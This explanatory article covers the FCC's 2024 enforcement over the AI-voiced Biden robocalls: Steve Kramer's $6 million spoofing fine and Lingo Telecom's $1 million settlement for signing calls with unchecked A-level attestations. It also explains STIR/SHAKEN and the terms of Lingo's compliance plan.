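# Lingo Telecom's $1 million FCC settlement over the Biden deepfake robocalls

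## Tracing the fake Biden calls to Lingo and Steve Kramer

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state got a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, had an acquaintance produce the voice with AI software, and made the calls appear to come from a local Democrat's phone number.

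The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone networks, brought two penalty cases over the calls. Lingo Telecom, a Michigan carrier that had put many of them on the public phone network, settled in August 2024 for $1 million and a compliance plan. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million the following month. Both cases concerned false caller ID, although most people know the affair as the Biden deepfake (a deepfake is a recording that makes someone appear to say what they never said). Lingo had vouched for a phone number without checking who was entitled to use it, and Kramer had made his calls display a number that was not his.

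### Making the call, 19 to 21 January

The fullest account of that weekend is the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer and drew on emails, texts, subpoena responses and a recorded interview with him. Kramer was experienced, and claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states.

On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, for a Sunday-night robocall of around 25,000 calls. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools and whom Kramer described as a street magician. The acquaintance used voice software from the website of ElevenLabs, which sells text-to-speech tools, and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150 through the payment app Venmo.

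The fake Biden voice first reminded listeners that the primary was on Tuesday and complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and nonpartisan voters to take part in the Republican primary. "What a bunch of malarkey," it said. Kramer told investigators he included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase and "gets people's attention". The voice then told listeners to save their vote for the November election and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. People who vote in the primary can still vote in November, and Kramer, an experienced consultant, knew this.

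Kramer still needed a number for the calls to display. He wanted one with a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he wanted it to belong to someone connected with the campaign to write in Biden, whose name was not on the primary ballot. He looked up the filings of the political action committee behind that campaign on the Federal Election Commission's website and took the cellphone number of its treasurer, a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party whom the FCC does not name. The committee was urging Democrats to turn out and write in Biden, but the calls that appeared to come from its treasurer urged them not to.

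Spoofing means making a call display a phone number other than the caller's. US law forbids it when the aim is to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

On Sunday Kramer told Voice Broadcasting to make the robocall appear to come from the treasurer's cellphone number. With his permission, the company added a last sentence, the only one not in the fake Biden voice, telling people to call that same number if they wanted no more calls.

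### From Kramer to the voters' phones

Voice Broadcasting did not put calls on the phone network itself. It used the services and equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership and control, which CyberScoop described as a Texas political marketing firm. Life passed the calls to carriers with access to the public network. The first carrier in a call's path is its originating provider, and for many of these calls that was Lingo. From there a call can cross several more networks before it reaches the carrier that serves the person at the other end. The path, then, ran:

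Kramer → Voice Broadcasting → Life Corporation → Lingo (or another originating provider) → the voters' own carriers

Kramer had allowed from 6:15 to 8:45 p.m. for the calls, but Voice Broadcasting placed the last one at 7:12. Life counted 9,581 calls in all. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed the fine against Lingo, reports that Lingo's records showed it had originated 3,978 of them, or a little over 40 percent. The other 5,603 must have entered the network through other carriers.

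In mid-May 2024, shortly before the FCC released that notice, Lingo told the agency that it had actually handled 13,235 calls from Life showing the treasurer's number, more than Life had reported for the whole campaign. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of its calculation. Kramer told investigators that he had sent the call to 5,000 people. The FCC based its cases on the figures of 9,581 and 3,978.

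Lingo also digitally signed each of its 3,978 calls with the highest available level of assurance that the caller had a right to use the number displayed. The FCC based its case against Lingo on those signatures, not on carrying the calls as such.

### Following the calls back

At about 6:17 p.m. that Sunday, a man phoned the treasurer to ask about a political call he had just received from the treasurer's number. The treasurer dismissed it, but by eight o'clock ten more calls had come in from unfamiliar numbers, and the treasurer returned one of them. The woman who answered said that President Biden had called her and that her caller ID had shown the name of the treasurer's spouse, who held the phone account. She asked to be taken off the list. On Monday morning the treasurer reported the calls to the New Hampshire attorney general's office as attempted voter suppression.

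Kramer told the magician over the phone that nobody could trace the call back because it was "spoofed". He was wrong, because although spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen, each carrier along the way still has a record of which company handed it the call. Investigators can therefore do a traceback, starting at the receiving end and asking one company after another where the call came from. In the US, this is done by the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium under the trade association USTelecom that holds the FCC's official registration for the work.

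The FCC's Enforcement Bureau worked with the group, the New Hampshire attorney general, the US Department of Justice and a task force of 51 attorneys general. By 31 January, the traceback had led to Lingo as an originating provider, and Lingo had named Life as the company that sent it the calls. In its 7 February response to an FCC subpoena, Life named Voice Broadcasting and that company's client, Kramer. The agency had therefore traced the calls back to Kramer seventeen days after they went out, about two weeks before the public learned who was behind them.

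By then the FCC's Enforcement Bureau had already sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter, dated 6 February, demanding that it stop originating unlawful robocalls. The same day, the bureau issued a public notice telling all US voice carriers that if Lingo did not effectively curb the illegal traffic within 48 hours, they could block or refuse all of its calls without legal liability. This was arguably a worse threat than a fine, because a carrier has little left to sell if no other carrier accepts its calls. The FCC could also make the threat without first proving a violation. Lingo replied on 7 February and again on 20 February. Meanwhile, New Hampshire and the task force sent their own demands to Life.

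The morning after the calls, Kramer texted the magician a link to a news story about them with the comment "shhhhhhh", and he kept quiet for a month. On 23 February the magician went public through NBC News, saying that he had made the recording for Kramer, who had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later, and on 29 February he told investigators that he had acted deliberately and would not apologize. He had done paid work for Dean Phillips, the congressman then challenging Biden for the nomination, but said that Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls.

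### How an FCC penalty case runs

The Enforcement Bureau investigates and can subpoena records. If the commissioners believe someone has broken a rule, they adopt a notice of apparent liability, which sets out the alleged violation and proposes a fine. The liability is "apparent" because the FCC has not yet reached a final finding. The accused can pay the fine or argue in writing that it should be reduced or cancelled.

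A contested or ignored notice can lead to a forfeiture order, in which the FCC finds a violation and imposes the fine. The two sides can instead agree to a consent decree, a settlement that ends the investigation and has the force of an FCC order. When setting a fine, the FCC must weigh the gravity of the violation and the offender's culpability, past record and ability to pay.

The commissioners adopted the notices against Lingo and Kramer on the same day. Lingo negotiated a settlement. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received his notice but neither paid nor contested the proposed fine, and the FCC imposed it in full.

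| Date (2024) | Lingo | Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Originates 3,978 of the calls | Has Voice Broadcasting place 9,581 calls |
| 6 February | FCC demands that it stop originating illegal robocalls | |
| 26 February | | Publicly accepts responsibility |
| 23 May | FCC adopts a notice proposing a $2 million fine (released 28 May) | FCC adopts a notice proposing a $6 million fine (released 24 May) |
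| 21 August | Consent decree: $1 million and a compliance plan | |
| 26 September | | FCC adopts the $6 million forfeiture order (released 30 September) |

### The law behind each penalty

The FCC charged Lingo under section 64.6301(a) of its rules. Since 30 June 2021, that section has required voice carriers, with some exceptions, to sign calls digitally under the STIR/SHAKEN technical standards, so that carriers that later handle a call can judge how far to trust the displayed number. The alleged violation was signing the calls incorrectly, and it did not depend on what the recording said or whether the voice was AI-generated.

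The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits spoofing. It had to show that he knowingly caused calls to carry misleading or inaccurate caller ID, and that he meant to defraud or cause harm. The FCC wrote that a violation does not depend on the content of the call, but that a cloned voice used with a false number may help to show the caller's intent. It treated the AI imitation of Biden as such evidence, counting it among the false statements Kramer used to try to deceive voters.

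A third law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that this phrase covers voices generated by AI. The ruling placed AI voices under the restrictions that already applied to other artificial voices, so a caller who has the recipient's consent may still use one. Swenson (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, overstated the ruling by writing that the agency had "outlawed" robocalls with AI-generated voices.

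Neither penalty was based on the ruling, although it came in the middle of the investigation. Kramer's message was a recording, so it counted as "artificial or prerecorded" regardless of how he had obtained the voice.

The ruling still stands, but on 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, petitioned the FCC for a large exception to the consent requirement. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the exception would let callers make noncommercial political calls to cellphones with an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI voice, without getting consent first. An AI voice would still count as artificial under the Act.

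The group's president, David McIntosh, argued in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as an automated call about a package delivery. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, answered that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters just when the harm would be greatest. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, also opposed the request. Comments closed on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson told Al Jazeera the agency does not intend to rule on the request.

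The FCC did change other rules under the 1991 Act that fall, on how people opt out of informational calls and how banks send fraud alerts. The law firm Wiley Rein, which had written Lingo's replies to the FCC in 2024, summarized the changes in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists bills in Congress, including one that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human being.

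Even if the FCC granted the Club for Growth's petition in full, a repeat of the New Hampshire calls would still be open to the same two charges. The petition concerns consent to artificial and prerecorded voices. Granting it would not allow callers to display the treasurer's number with intent to deceive, or excuse a carrier that vouched for that number without checking it.

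## Vouching for a caller's number: what the rules required and what Lingo did

The signatures at issue in the FCC's case against Lingo are a few lines of data that a carrier attaches to each call before passing it on. They contain information about the displayed number and who may use it, but not about the recorded message.

### How a carrier signs a call

STIR/SHAKEN joins the work of two groups of engineers. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, called Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR), wrote protocols for authenticating caller ID. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards body, then worked with another industry group to write SHAKEN, which fixes how carriers put those protocols into practice. The system works only where calls travel over internet-protocol networks. Going by the background part of the FCC's *Eighth Report and Order*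 (2024), a signed call goes through these steps:

1. **Certificate.** Before it can sign anything, a carrier applies for a token to the company that administers the system. It generally needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an assigned company number and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers certify what they do about illegal calls. It then takes the token to one of eleven approved certification authorities, which issues a digital certificate. With the certificate the carrier can prove to other carriers that it is who it claims to be.
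2. **Choice of level.** When a customer places a call, the originating provider picks an attestation level, A, B or C, according to what it knows about the customer and the number.
3. **Signed header.** The carrier's equipment bundles the displayed number, the carrier's identity and the level, and signs the bundle with a private key that only the carrier holds. The bundle goes into the "Identity" header of the message that sets up the call.
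4. **Transit.** Carriers in the middle of the path must pass the header on unaltered.
5. **Check.** The carrier serving the person at the other end uses the matching public key to test the signature. If the test succeeds, it knows which company signed the call and that nobody has changed the number or the level on the way.
6. **Use.** That carrier can feed the result, with other data, into the analytics software that decides whether to block a call or label it as likely spam.

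The signature records what one carrier claims to know about a call. It does not block the call by itself, and the carrier at the receiving end decides how to use the information. The cryptographic check cannot show whether the claim is true, so a false A-level attestation passes as easily as an accurate one. The signature does identify the carrier that signed the call, which helps with tracebacks.

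When it announced the case, the FCC (2024) said Lingo's signatures had made other carriers less likely to detect the calls as spoofed. That is plausible, since the software treats a call with an A-level attestation as safer. But the FCC published nothing on how the receiving carriers treated these calls, or how they would have treated them with a lower attestation level.

### What A, B and C mean

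The technical standard ATIS-1000074 defines the levels by three criteria, and A and B differ only in the third.

| Criterion | A (full) | B (partial) | C (gateway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier is responsible for putting the call on the internet-protocol network | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| It has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify the customer | Yes | Yes | No |
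| It has established a verified association between the customer and the number | Yes | No | No |

The typical C call comes from abroad through an international gateway whose operator doesn't know who started it. An honest caller can get a B, because many businesses display a number they got from a different carrier, and the carrier signing the call may have no proof that the number is theirs.

In the notice against Lingo, the FCC quoted the examples that ATIS-1000074 gives of how a carrier can verify the link between customer and number:

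- The carrier assigned the number to the customer itself.
- The number belongs to a range assigned to a business or wholesale customer.
- The carrier has ascertained that the customer is authorized to use the number, for instance through a business agreement or evidence that the customer has access to it. This covers numbers that another carrier assigned.
- No customer holds the number permanently, but the carrier can track which customer uses it for certain calls or during a certain period.

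The FCC did not quote another sentence from the standard that would have helped Lingo: "Ultimately it is up to service provider policy to decide" what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, though a carrier's reputation may depend on how rigorous it has been. The sentence appears two years later in the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) on call signing, taken from the 2022 edition of the standard.

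### The form of July 2021

On 30 June 2021, the deadline for adopting STIR/SHAKEN, Lingo (then called Matrix Telecom) certified to the FCC that it had implemented the system across its whole network. A one-page checkbox form that Lingo drafted for its customer Life is dated 2 July. In it, Life declared itself eligible for level A on calls showing numbers that Lingo had not supplied, promised to identify its own customers, and certified that it "has a verified association with the telephone number used for the call".

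Lingo then gave an A to every call Life sent, including the 3,978 New Hampshire calls two and a half years later, even though Kramer was not dealing with Life directly. Of the standard's examples, only the one about business agreements might fit the treasurer's cellphone number. Lingo had not assigned the number to Life, either singly or in a range, and it already had a permanent holder, the treasurer's spouse. The only basis for an A was therefore the form, which covered any number Life's customers might later display.

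On the ordinary reading of the definitions, these calls qualified for a B rating. Lingo had put them on the network and knew Life well, but it had not checked the number. Lingo could have signed them B and carried them without breaking the signing rule.

### Two explanations and a late disclosure

Lingo gave the FCC two explanations for the calls' A-level attestation. In its 20 February 2024 response to the cease-and-desist letter, it said the switch handling Life's calls had "inadvertently" signed them at that level, and that it was working on a remedy. The FCC subpoenaed Lingo on 13 March. In its response two weeks later, Lingo said it had verified ownership of the number "through a contractual relationship with Life", and that its policy allowed an A whenever a customer made the kind of certification Life had made in 2021.

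The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the A-level attestation followed from company policy, the switch worked as Lingo intended. The FCC wrote that it was unclear which account was accurate, but that Lingo had apparently broken the rule either way. That is right, because in both accounts no one at Lingo checked the number.

A second subpoena followed on 9 May. In its answer of 15 May, Lingo gave the unchecked figure of 13,235 calls, all of which it had signed with an A-level attestation. The FCC did not explain the gap between that figure and Life's count for the whole campaign. If Lingo's figure is right, either Life's count was badly off or the two companies were counting different things.

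The settlement that August returned to the earlier count of 3,978 calls and omitted the larger figure and the faulty switch. The FCC's *Order* (2024) sets out the terms, and in it Lingo admits to a fuller version of the policy account. Lingo gave customers like Life an A for numbers it had assigned to them. Customers who also bought a type of connection that let them display other carriers' numbers could get an A for those too, if they certified their link to the numbers. In Life's case, Lingo said it had relied on the certification, its earlier research into Life as a customer, and Life's traffic patterns over 16 years.

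The added grounds, research into Life and a long record of its traffic, help to show who Life is, which is the second criterion in the table. They don't help to show whether Life or one of its clients could use a particular New Hampshire cellphone number. Lingo admitted that it took no further steps to find out.

### Is a blanket form evidence?

The FCC's legal argument starts from the word "fully" in section 64.6301(a), which requires carriers to "fully implement" STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's rules define STIR/SHAKEN as the industry's technical standards, so a carrier that signs a call at a level the standards do not allow for that call also breaks the FCC's rule.

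The next step concerns who must do the verifying. The standard reserves an A for a carrier that has itself "established a verified association" with the number. In the notice, the FCC concluded that a carrier cannot meet this with a "generic, blanket, check-the-box 'agreement'" that moves the whole job to the customer. Life had no connection with the treasurer's number, and a contract between Life and Lingo could not create one. Lingo had no evidence about the number from any other source, and apparently no practice of checking whether Life's certification was reliable or of reviewing it from time to time. (It later told the FCC that it would review its attestations every quarter.)

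The FCC also cited the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, the industry body that sets policy for the certificates. The authority's list of improper attestations includes any A-level attestation on an illegally spoofed call. Read literally, that would apply even to a carrier that had checked carefully but been deceived by forged documents. The FCC did not need to rely on that reading, because Lingo had not checked the number at all.

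The notice is less convincing on "know your customer", the duty to take "affirmative, effective measures" against customers who would use the network for illegal calls. The FCC wrote that if Lingo had applied those principles, it would likely have discovered the hoax and prevented what followed. But Lingo's customer was Life, which it had known for 16 years, and researching Life would not have revealed that Kramer had copied a number from a campaign finance filing. Lingo would have had to ask for proof about the number itself. By Life's count, other carriers delivered more than half of the campaign's calls, so Lingo could not have stopped those by refusing its share.

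Two of the five commissioners, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, voted for the notice but did not fully endorse its reasoning. Carr pointed out that the FCC was accusing Lingo only of choosing the wrong level, not of ignoring STIR/SHAKEN. He warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", in which an agency invents a new duty while punishing someone for failing to meet it. He said he would keep an open mind until the final decision.

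Simington went further, arguing that relying on a one-page form "might not be the most sympathetic defense" but was a reasonable one, because the FCC had never demanded more. It had left the matter to an industry group, and Lingo "probably complied with industry standards". If those standards were lax, he said, the FCC had repeatedly approved of them. He also asked whether other carriers now needed new contracts with every client, what those contracts should say, and whether carriers should expect a fine of $1,000 a call if they got it wrong. In his view, the FCC may make rules this way in an emergency but must then immediately start writing proper ones.

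The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. The FCC has the better case on what an A requires. The standard mentions business agreements as a means by which the carrier "has ascertained" that a customer may use a number, but a carrier learns nothing about any particular number from a promise covering every number a customer might ever display. Simington's objection is strong on whether Lingo had fair warning. The standard left the question to each carrier's own policy, and when the FCC adopted its know-your-customer rule, it told carriers they could comply "in a number of ways". Relying on the form would have been poor policy but perhaps not obviously illegal, and a carrier's lawyer reading those texts in 2021 could have approved it in good faith.

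No court weighed the two positions. In the consent decree, Lingo admitted the facts about its policy and its signatures, including which level it gave the calls and why. It made no other admissions and gave up its right to challenge the settlement. The head of the Enforcement Bureau signed for the FCC, so the commissioners never voted on a final finding, and Carr, who had kept an open mind, never had to state a conclusion. Yet in its 2026 notice on call signing, the FCC cites the settlement as "finding" that Lingo had mis-assigned the level, which Lingo did not admit in the decree.

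### Has the FCC written the standard since?

The FCC has proposed one. The first new rules on signing after the Lingo case, adopted in November 2024, covered carriers that pay someone else to sign their calls. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for STIR/SHAKEN Rules* (2025), a carrier may outsource the technical act of signing if it makes all decisions about attestation levels itself and has the calls signed with its own certificate. The rules took effect on 18 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). They specify who must choose the level, but not how much evidence an A requires.

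In spring 2026 the FCC, with Carr now as chairman, issued two proposals that come much closer. In its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) on know-your-customer rules, adopted on 30 April, the FCC acknowledged that the existing rule prescribes no specific measures. It asked whether originating providers should have to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and a second phone number. High-volume customers would also have to state how they plan to use the service. The FCC modelled parts of this on the Lingo settlement, including the corporate records a carrier might have to inspect. It proposed a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call, and asked whether a carrier that meets its expectations should be safe from enforcement. Quirk (2026), in *FCC sets comment deadlines in the expanded know your customer rulemaking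 proceeding*, reported that the comment period would close with replies on 27 July.

The second proposal addresses the question Simington raised. The commissioners adopted it 3–0 on 20 May, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), whose publisher, the American Bankers Association, had backed the proposal. The FCC blames improper attestations mainly on "a lack of specificity" about what carriers may do to satisfy each criterion, and says that some carriers have read the standard's sentence about their own policy too broadly. The FCC thus concedes much of Simington's point, since the rule is unlikely to have been clearer in 2021.

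The FCC later wrote the three levels into its own rules and named two acceptable ways to verify a number. In the simpler one, the carrier that signs the call also assigned the number. If another carrier assigned it, that carrier could issue a "delegate certificate", a digital credential that the holder shows to the carrier signing the call. Life's form would not have met either standard. Kramer's calls could have received an A only with a credential from the carrier that had assigned the treasurer's number, which Kramer had no right to, but they could still have gone out with a B.

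The FCC supported the proposal with figures that companies and trade groups had sent it:

- Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, reported in October 2025 that 48 percent of illegal calls carried an A. Among the carriers that sign the most robocalls, the share of robocall traffic with an A was 93.4 percent.
- The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B.
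- Transaction Network Services, which analyzes call traffic for carriers, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain large carriers had given an A to about 8 percent of theirs, and smaller carriers to 57 percent.

All three sources have a commercial interest in stricter rules or better caller identification, and the bankers' figure is hard to use because a B on a spoofed call may be correct. The figures on invalid numbers are the strongest evidence, because no customer can have a right to display an invalid number. Every A on such a call is therefore a mistake or a lie. Together, the figures suggest that Lingo's habit of signing without checking was common, which fits Simington's guess about industry practice, and that the FCC's case against Lingo did little to end it.

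The industry has done little to police itself. A carrier that loses its token can no longer get certificates, but the Governance Authority told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked tokens only from carriers that failed to pay their fees or report their revenue. It has also revoked some after the FCC took action against a carrier. The FCC now proposes to make the Authority investigate complaints and report every quarter. A fact sheet for the draft, the FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), also lists a plan to require carriers to block calls that arrive unsigned. Whether a call is signed would then directly affect whether it goes through, which it doesn't today.

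*FCC Proposes Significant Expansion of Know-Your-Upstream Provider and STIR/SHAKEN Requirements* (2026), by Wiley Rein, Lingo's law firm in the case, calls the greater oversight of call signing a "significant shift" for the FCC. As of late November 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted either spring proposal. The robocall rules it adopted that month concern an earlier step, access to phone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will need new national-security certifications before they can get US numbers directly. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the vote, on 19 November, also barred several Chinese telecom firms from such access.

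## Setting the penalty and settling: $1 million and a compliance plan

After concluding that Lingo's signatures apparently broke the rules, the FCC had to set a penalty. Neither its penalty guidelines nor its earlier decisions gave an amount for a wrong attestation.

### How the FCC reached $2 million

The Communications Act allowed a fine of up to $24,496 for each violation. Within that limit, the FCC usually starts from a base amount for the type of violation and adjusts it for factors such as intent and harm. For Lingo, it used the base amount from its spoofing cases, $1,000 a call. It reasoned that STIR/SHAKEN exists to counter spoofing, and that a carrier that gives a spoofed call an A-level attestation adds to the harm because other carriers use the signature when deciding what to block. The FCC counted each call as a separate violation, as it does for spoofing, because a carrier signs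 each call separately.

The comparison with spoofing is stronger on harm than on blame. Spoofing is illegal only when the caller has a wrongful aim. The FCC called Lingo's violations "willful" and "repeated", which are the statute's words, but did not accuse the company of wanting to deceive anyone. A carrier that had failed to check a number therefore faced the same starting rate as callers who had set out to deceive people. But the rate was not severe, since $1,000 is about 4 percent of the maximum.

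The FCC then multiplied the $1,000 by 2,000 calls, although Lingo's own records showed 3,978. Staff had individually verified that those 2,000 calls displayed the treasurer's number and carried an A-level attestation. The FCC also took this approach from the spoofing cases, where it had held that a fine based on a verified subset is enough to punish the conduct and deter a repeat. It didn't explain why it stopped at 2,000. The round number suggests that staff stopped when they thought they had enough, not because they ran out of calls they could verify.

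The FCC did not adjust the amount up or down, so the use of an AI voice did not increase it. The agency did warn that weak customer checks increase the danger from AI and spoofing together, and said it would consider higher fines case by case. The FCC must formally warn some companies before proposing a fine, but it did not have to warn Lingo because the company held an authorization for international service dating from 1990 and had certified itself in the Robocall Mitigation Database.

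The result depends heavily on which calls one counts:

| Calls counted | At $1,000 a call | At the legal maximum | The $1 million settlement, per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 verified by the FCC | $2.0 million | $49.0 million | $500 |
| 3,978 in Lingo's records | $4.0 million | $97.4 million | about $251 |
| 13,235 in Lingo's late, unchecked disclosure | $13.2 million | $324.2 million | about $76 |

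### What each side gave up

Lingo had strongly disagreed with the FCC's action and called it an attempt to impose new rules retroactively, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). Carr and Simington had raised a similar objection. Lingo and the FCC nevertheless settled for half the proposed penalty on 21 August 2024, 85 days after the FCC released its notice.

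The FCC did not explain the discount, but it wrote in the consent decree that it was ending the investigation partly "to avoid further expenditure of public resources". The doubts of two of its five commissioners probably helped Lingo too, since the company could have cited them against the agency in a contested case.

Lingo's admission covers only the two paragraphs of the decree that describe the company's signatures and the policy behind them. Lingo did not admit that it had broken section 64.6301(a), and the admission does not cover the paragraphs about the fake Biden voice and the spoofed caller ID. Lingo also limited the admission to the decree and to civil enforcement by the FCC, which was useful because voters were suing the company over the same calls.

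In return, the FCC ended its investigation. It promised not to use the facts it had gathered to open another case on the same matters unless new material evidence emerged, and not to use those matters to question whether Lingo was fit to hold FCC licences. The second promise may have mattered more to Lingo than the discount, because a carrier that loses its authorizations can lose whole lines of business. The FCC kept its right to investigate new violations and to rule on complaints from others.

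The first promise covers facts developed up to the day of the settlement, and Lingo had reported its figure of 13,235 calls three months earlier. The FCC did not discuss the consequence, but it appears to have given up any separate case over the 9,257 calls beyond the earlier count, unless new facts emerge. At $1,000 each, those calls would have added more than $9 million to the proposed fine. The agency may have decided that the figure was wrong, or that checking it was not worth the effort, but it has not published a conclusion about the figure.

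Lingo owed $100,000 of the $1 million within 30 days and the rest in three instalments of $300,000, the last of them after 365 days. If it missed any deadline, the unpaid balance would fall due immediately and without notice. Interest would then run at the US prime rate plus 4.75 percentage points, and Lingo would owe the government's collection costs and lawyers' fees.

### Carrying out the compliance plan

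The money was the simpler half of the bargain. The plan gave Lingo's managers a series of deadlines, which, counted from 21 August 2024 and set beside the payments, fall as follows:

| Deadline | What Lingo had to do |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2024 | Name a compliance officer, put the plan into effect, distribute a manual and pay $100,000 |
| 20 October 2024 | Finish training the staff concerned |
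| 19 November 2024 | Begin following the new operating procedures and file a first compliance report |
| 19 December 2024 | Pay $300,000 |
| 18 May 2025 | Pay $300,000 |
| 21 August 2025 | Pay the last $300,000 and file a second report |
| 21 August 2026 | File a third report |
| 21 August 2027 | The plan expires, unless the FCC has extended it |

The November deadline came two weeks after the 2024 presidential election. Lingo may well have changed its practice sooner, but the settlement did not require it to follow the new signing procedure during the campaign.

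Lingo had to designate a senior manager for the compliance job, who needed specific knowledge of the STIR/SHAKEN rules before starting. CyberScoop's *Telecom behind AI-powered Biden robocall agrees to $1 million FCC fine* (2024) incorrectly reports that Lingo had to hire someone for the role. Lingo already had a chief compliance officer, to whom the FCC had addressed its cease-and-desist letter in February.

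The officer writes the manual and a step-by-step checklist, and runs training for all employees and agents whose duties relate to Lingo's obligations under communications law. New staff have 30 days to complete the training, and everyone repeats it each year. Anyone who notices a violation must know how to tell the officer, because Lingo has 15 days from discovering one to report it to the FCC. The report must explain what happened, how and when Lingo will fix it, and what Lingo will do to prevent another violation.

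For each compliance report, the officer also certifies under penalty of perjury that the plan is in place, that the company has followed the procedures and that it has reported every violation it knows of. An officer who cannot certify all this must describe each failure in detail. A breach of the decree counts as a violation of an FCC order, which the agency can punish separately. The agency can also extend the plan by 12 months for each instance of non-compliance.

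The FCC still depends largely on what Lingo tells it. The decree requires no outside auditor or regular testing of a sample of signed calls. The threat of perjury gives the officer a strong reason not to lie, but Lingo's reports will not include violations that nobody at the company notices.

The operating procedures, attached to the decree, are more specific than the plan around them:

- **Signing.** Lingo may give a call an A only if Lingo itself provided the displayed number to the calling party.
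- **Business customers.** Before selling a company a SIP trunk, an internet connection that carries many calls at once from the customer's phone system to the public network, Lingo must collect its legal name, place of formation, tax or registration number, address and working phone number. It must also see recent proof that the company is in good standing, and evidence of what it does, such as a website or storefront. The person placing the order must show authority to act for the company.
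- **Individual customers.** A person buying the same product must provide a name, address, phone number and line of business.
- **Past cases.** Lingo must confirm that no court or agency has made a final ruling against the customer for breaking robocall laws.
- **Other carriers.** Before passing on another carrier's calls, Lingo must collect the same corporate records, check that the carrier has an active entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, and confirm with the Industry Traceback Group that it has answered every traceback request on time over the past year. The carrier must also forbid illegal calls in its own contracts and have some means of making its clients and staff obey the law.
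- **Payment.** Lingo may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls.

For many of the customer details, Lingo needs a supporting record, such as a government document, a lease or a report from a commercial fraud-prevention database. The law firm Mintz, in its *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024), describes these checks as applying to "each customer", which is too broad because the detailed list covers only customers who buy SIP trunks, as Life did.

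The signing procedure is stricter than the industry standard, which lets a carrier give an A to another carrier's number if it has established that the customer may use it. Lingo gave up that option. The solution is blunt, but employees no longer have to decide whether a form or contract counts as evidence, which is the judgement Lingo got wrong. It also disadvantages some honest customers. A clinic that buys its connection from Lingo but keeps a number from its old carrier can get no more than a B, even with perfect proof that the number is its own.

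All of these duties end when the plan expires in August 2027, unless the FCC extends it. Lingo will then have to follow only the rules that apply to every carrier at that time.

### Would the plan have stopped the January calls?

Nobody can rerun the calls, but one can reason through what would have happened if Lingo had followed these procedures in January 2024.

The procedures would have changed the calls' signatures. Lingo had not provided the treasurer's number, so it could not have given the calls an A, whatever Life had certified. It could still have signed them with a B, and nothing in the procedures would have required it to refuse them. The voters' carriers would then have received a weaker assurance, and their software might have blocked more of the calls or labelled them as likely spam, though it is not known how many more.

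The customer checks would probably not have stopped the calls unless they had turned up an old robocall ruling against Life. Life had been buying service from Lingo for 16 years and could presumably have produced its registration papers, tax number and address within a day. Its business would not have looked suspicious either. The procedures give "political consulting" as an example of what a customer might do, and political calls are normal two days before a primary.

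Kramer's name would not have appeared in those papers, because he had hired Voice Broadcasting, which used Life's equipment, and Lingo's checks cover only its own customer. The checks on other carriers reach at least one step further back, because they cover contracts with clients, but they apply when Lingo passes on calls as a gateway or intermediary, and it was the originating provider for the New Hampshire calls. Even if Lingo had treated Life as a carrier, it would have learned about Life's contracts and traceback record, not about a particular client or the number he had spoofed. The ban on untraceable payments would not have caught Kramer either, since he was not Lingo's customer.

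The plan might have worked indirectly, because a company that knows its calls will get only a B-level attestation may start asking clients to prove that a number is theirs. Voice Broadcasting might then have questioned Kramer's request. But B was already the correct level for these calls under the industry standard, and the procedures do not require a customer like Life to check more carefully after receiving one. The decree also did not bind the other carriers that handled the rest of the calls.

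Officials and campaigners nevertheless praised the settlement largely as a response to AI. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said that callers who use AI should tell the people they call. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, agreed and called deepfakes "an existential threat to our democracy", WBUR reported. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, welcomed the outcome as a big win for honest elections, according to CyberScoop.

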